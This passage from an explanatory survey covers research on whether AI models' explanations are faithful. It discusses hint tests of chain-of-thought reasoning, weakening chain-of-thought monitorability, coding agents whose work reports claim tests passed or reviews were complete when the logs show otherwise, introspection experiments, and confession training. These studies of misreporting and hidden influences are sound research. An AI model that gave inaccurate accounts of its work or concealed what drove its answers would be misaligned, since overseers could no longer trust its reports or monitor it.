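Researchers can also test an explanation without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks a particular option is correct. The method resembles Debrief's, which removed one part of a situation and ran the decision again.

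The best-known results are from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such influences significantly more often than other models.

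Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, which made 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. In these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. Differences of a few points mean little, though, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

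A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answers are shorter and omit most of the reasoning. In either case, a person who reads only the answer usually won't learn of the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that this kind of test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text has to leave out most of what a network did. In their experiments, giving models more room to reason greatly increased how often they mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. Many of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

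SHRDLU's explanations were incomplete too, but the goals it gave were still real reasons for its moves. Leaving out the professor's hint is more serious, because the model would have given a different answer without the hint, and anyone who asks why it chose that option needs to know this.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder hints, which the model had to work out before using. Working them out generally required written steps, which a reader could see.

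METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) draws a similar conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad for long calculations and plans rather than as a story about its thinking. A scratchpad can be useful evidence even if it leaves things out, just as a student's rough working shows how they reached an answer without recording everything they thought.

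Researchers can test whether a model depends on its scratchpad by changing the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. This is the same kind of test as changing the WHY property of a SHRDLU event. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

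Even when a model needs written reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may not answer every question about what the model did. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). Written arithmetic can show how an agent calculated the size of a space on the table without showing why it chose to put the pyramid there.

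The scratchpad may also become less useful as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models struggled to control what their reasoning showed, which makes it harder for them to hide things. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was predicting that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their scratchpads. Better initial training lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, and some later training can help them control what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model.

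The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before their release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

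### Reports that don't match the log

Claims about what an agent did are easier to check than claims about why, because researchers can compare them with the log. Two studies from late 2026 did this with SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found claims like these:

| The agent's claim | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| All the tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no run of the tests |
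| It pushed its changes to the remote copy of the project | Edits and status checks, but no push |
| The number of to-do items rose from 6 to 14 | Six existing items and four new ones |
| The requested work is "Done" | Real changes, which the agent sent to the wrong place |

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't support it, so the term mostly concerns what happened rather than what caused it.

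Of a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Only 25 claims gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish, and the examples concern faults in software, not the agent's own motives. In one example, an agent named one component as the reason an audio player was silent, although it had observed nothing that identified that component as the cause.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much the agents left out of their reports. A typical session had 59 tool calls, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, the agents mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, because a list of 59 calls would be tedious to read, and SHRDLU also left its smallest steps out of its answers. But the agents often claimed a result, such as passing tests, without mentioning any step that could have established it.

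When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The comparison is rough because it sorts all actions into six broad types, but it shows a problem that SHRDLU avoided. SHRDLU's hand always followed the plan, while the coding agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

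Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also planned to use a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim. When they checked 99 of its judgements by hand, the model had accepted 67% of the claims and the human reader only 36%, so they drew no conclusions from that part of the study. Other automatic checks may work better. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors. Compared with the human judgements, it found about 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A detector like this can check whether an agent ran the tests, but it can't tell why the agent moved the pyramid unless the records contain the reason.

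Both studies used ordinary work, so some tasks may have been unclear or impossible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tested 12 models on file-review tasks that they could complete. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, then used the tool records to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

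In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. A separate language model classified the reports, using the list of unopened files. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers had designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates may not apply to simpler work.

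An agent's admission of failure seems to be better evidence than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Experiments on introspection

Models can sometimes answer questions about themselves without guessing. Lindsey and colleagues found parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that help it recognise the limits of its knowledge. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Like SHRDLU, which refused to explain an event that had not happened, the model did not invent an answer to fit the question.

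In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check whether the model named it correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an inserted thought when there wasn't one. So the model could sometimes detect a change in its own internal state.

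Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it acted. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said that the word was an accident. When he repeated the test after inserting the pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the earlier text, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same both times, so the model must have been using something from its earlier internal activity, in effect a record that Lindsey had falsified.

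In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could describe how they make choices. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on examples of choices, such as which home to buy, based on randomly chosen weights for features like size and price. The examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered to them, the models gave answers fairly close to the weights revealed by their own choices. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. This rules out the explanation that Nisbett and Wilson gave for many correct reports by people.

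In Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), *LogAct*, agents "introspect" in a simpler sense, by reading a log of their own actions. The system adds each action to the log before carrying it out, so that separate programs can stop the action. In tests, the agents used the log to recover from failures and to find problems with their own performance. A successful recovery is an outside check that the agent has understood what happened, but another agent could have read the same log.

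### Training models to explain themselves and admit faults

Developers can also train models to give more accurate explanations. Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report their weights accurately improved their reports about other kinds of choice. Belinda Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), trained models to describe what their internal features represent and which parts of the input affect their answers. The researchers found the correct descriptions by experiment, for instance by removing a hint and seeing whether the answer changed.

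Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings. The explanations were still new text, as in the addition example, but training had tied them to measurements of what the model did. They covered only questions the researchers could already test, and no equivalent set of correct answers exists for why an agent chose one plan over another during a long task.

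In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, in which it lists its instructions and says whether it followed them. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The researchers could check this because they had built the tests around particular kinds of misbehaviour. A person can learn from such a confession that the agent broke a rule, but the tests didn't establish whether any reason the agent gave was the real one.

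OpenAI's model o3 had made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released after this training. When the models had reviewed only part of the material, 48.4% of their reports claimed that they had read everything, and 93.6% either made that claim or didn't disclose the gap. The study didn't test versions of the models without honesty training, so the figures don't show whether the training helped.
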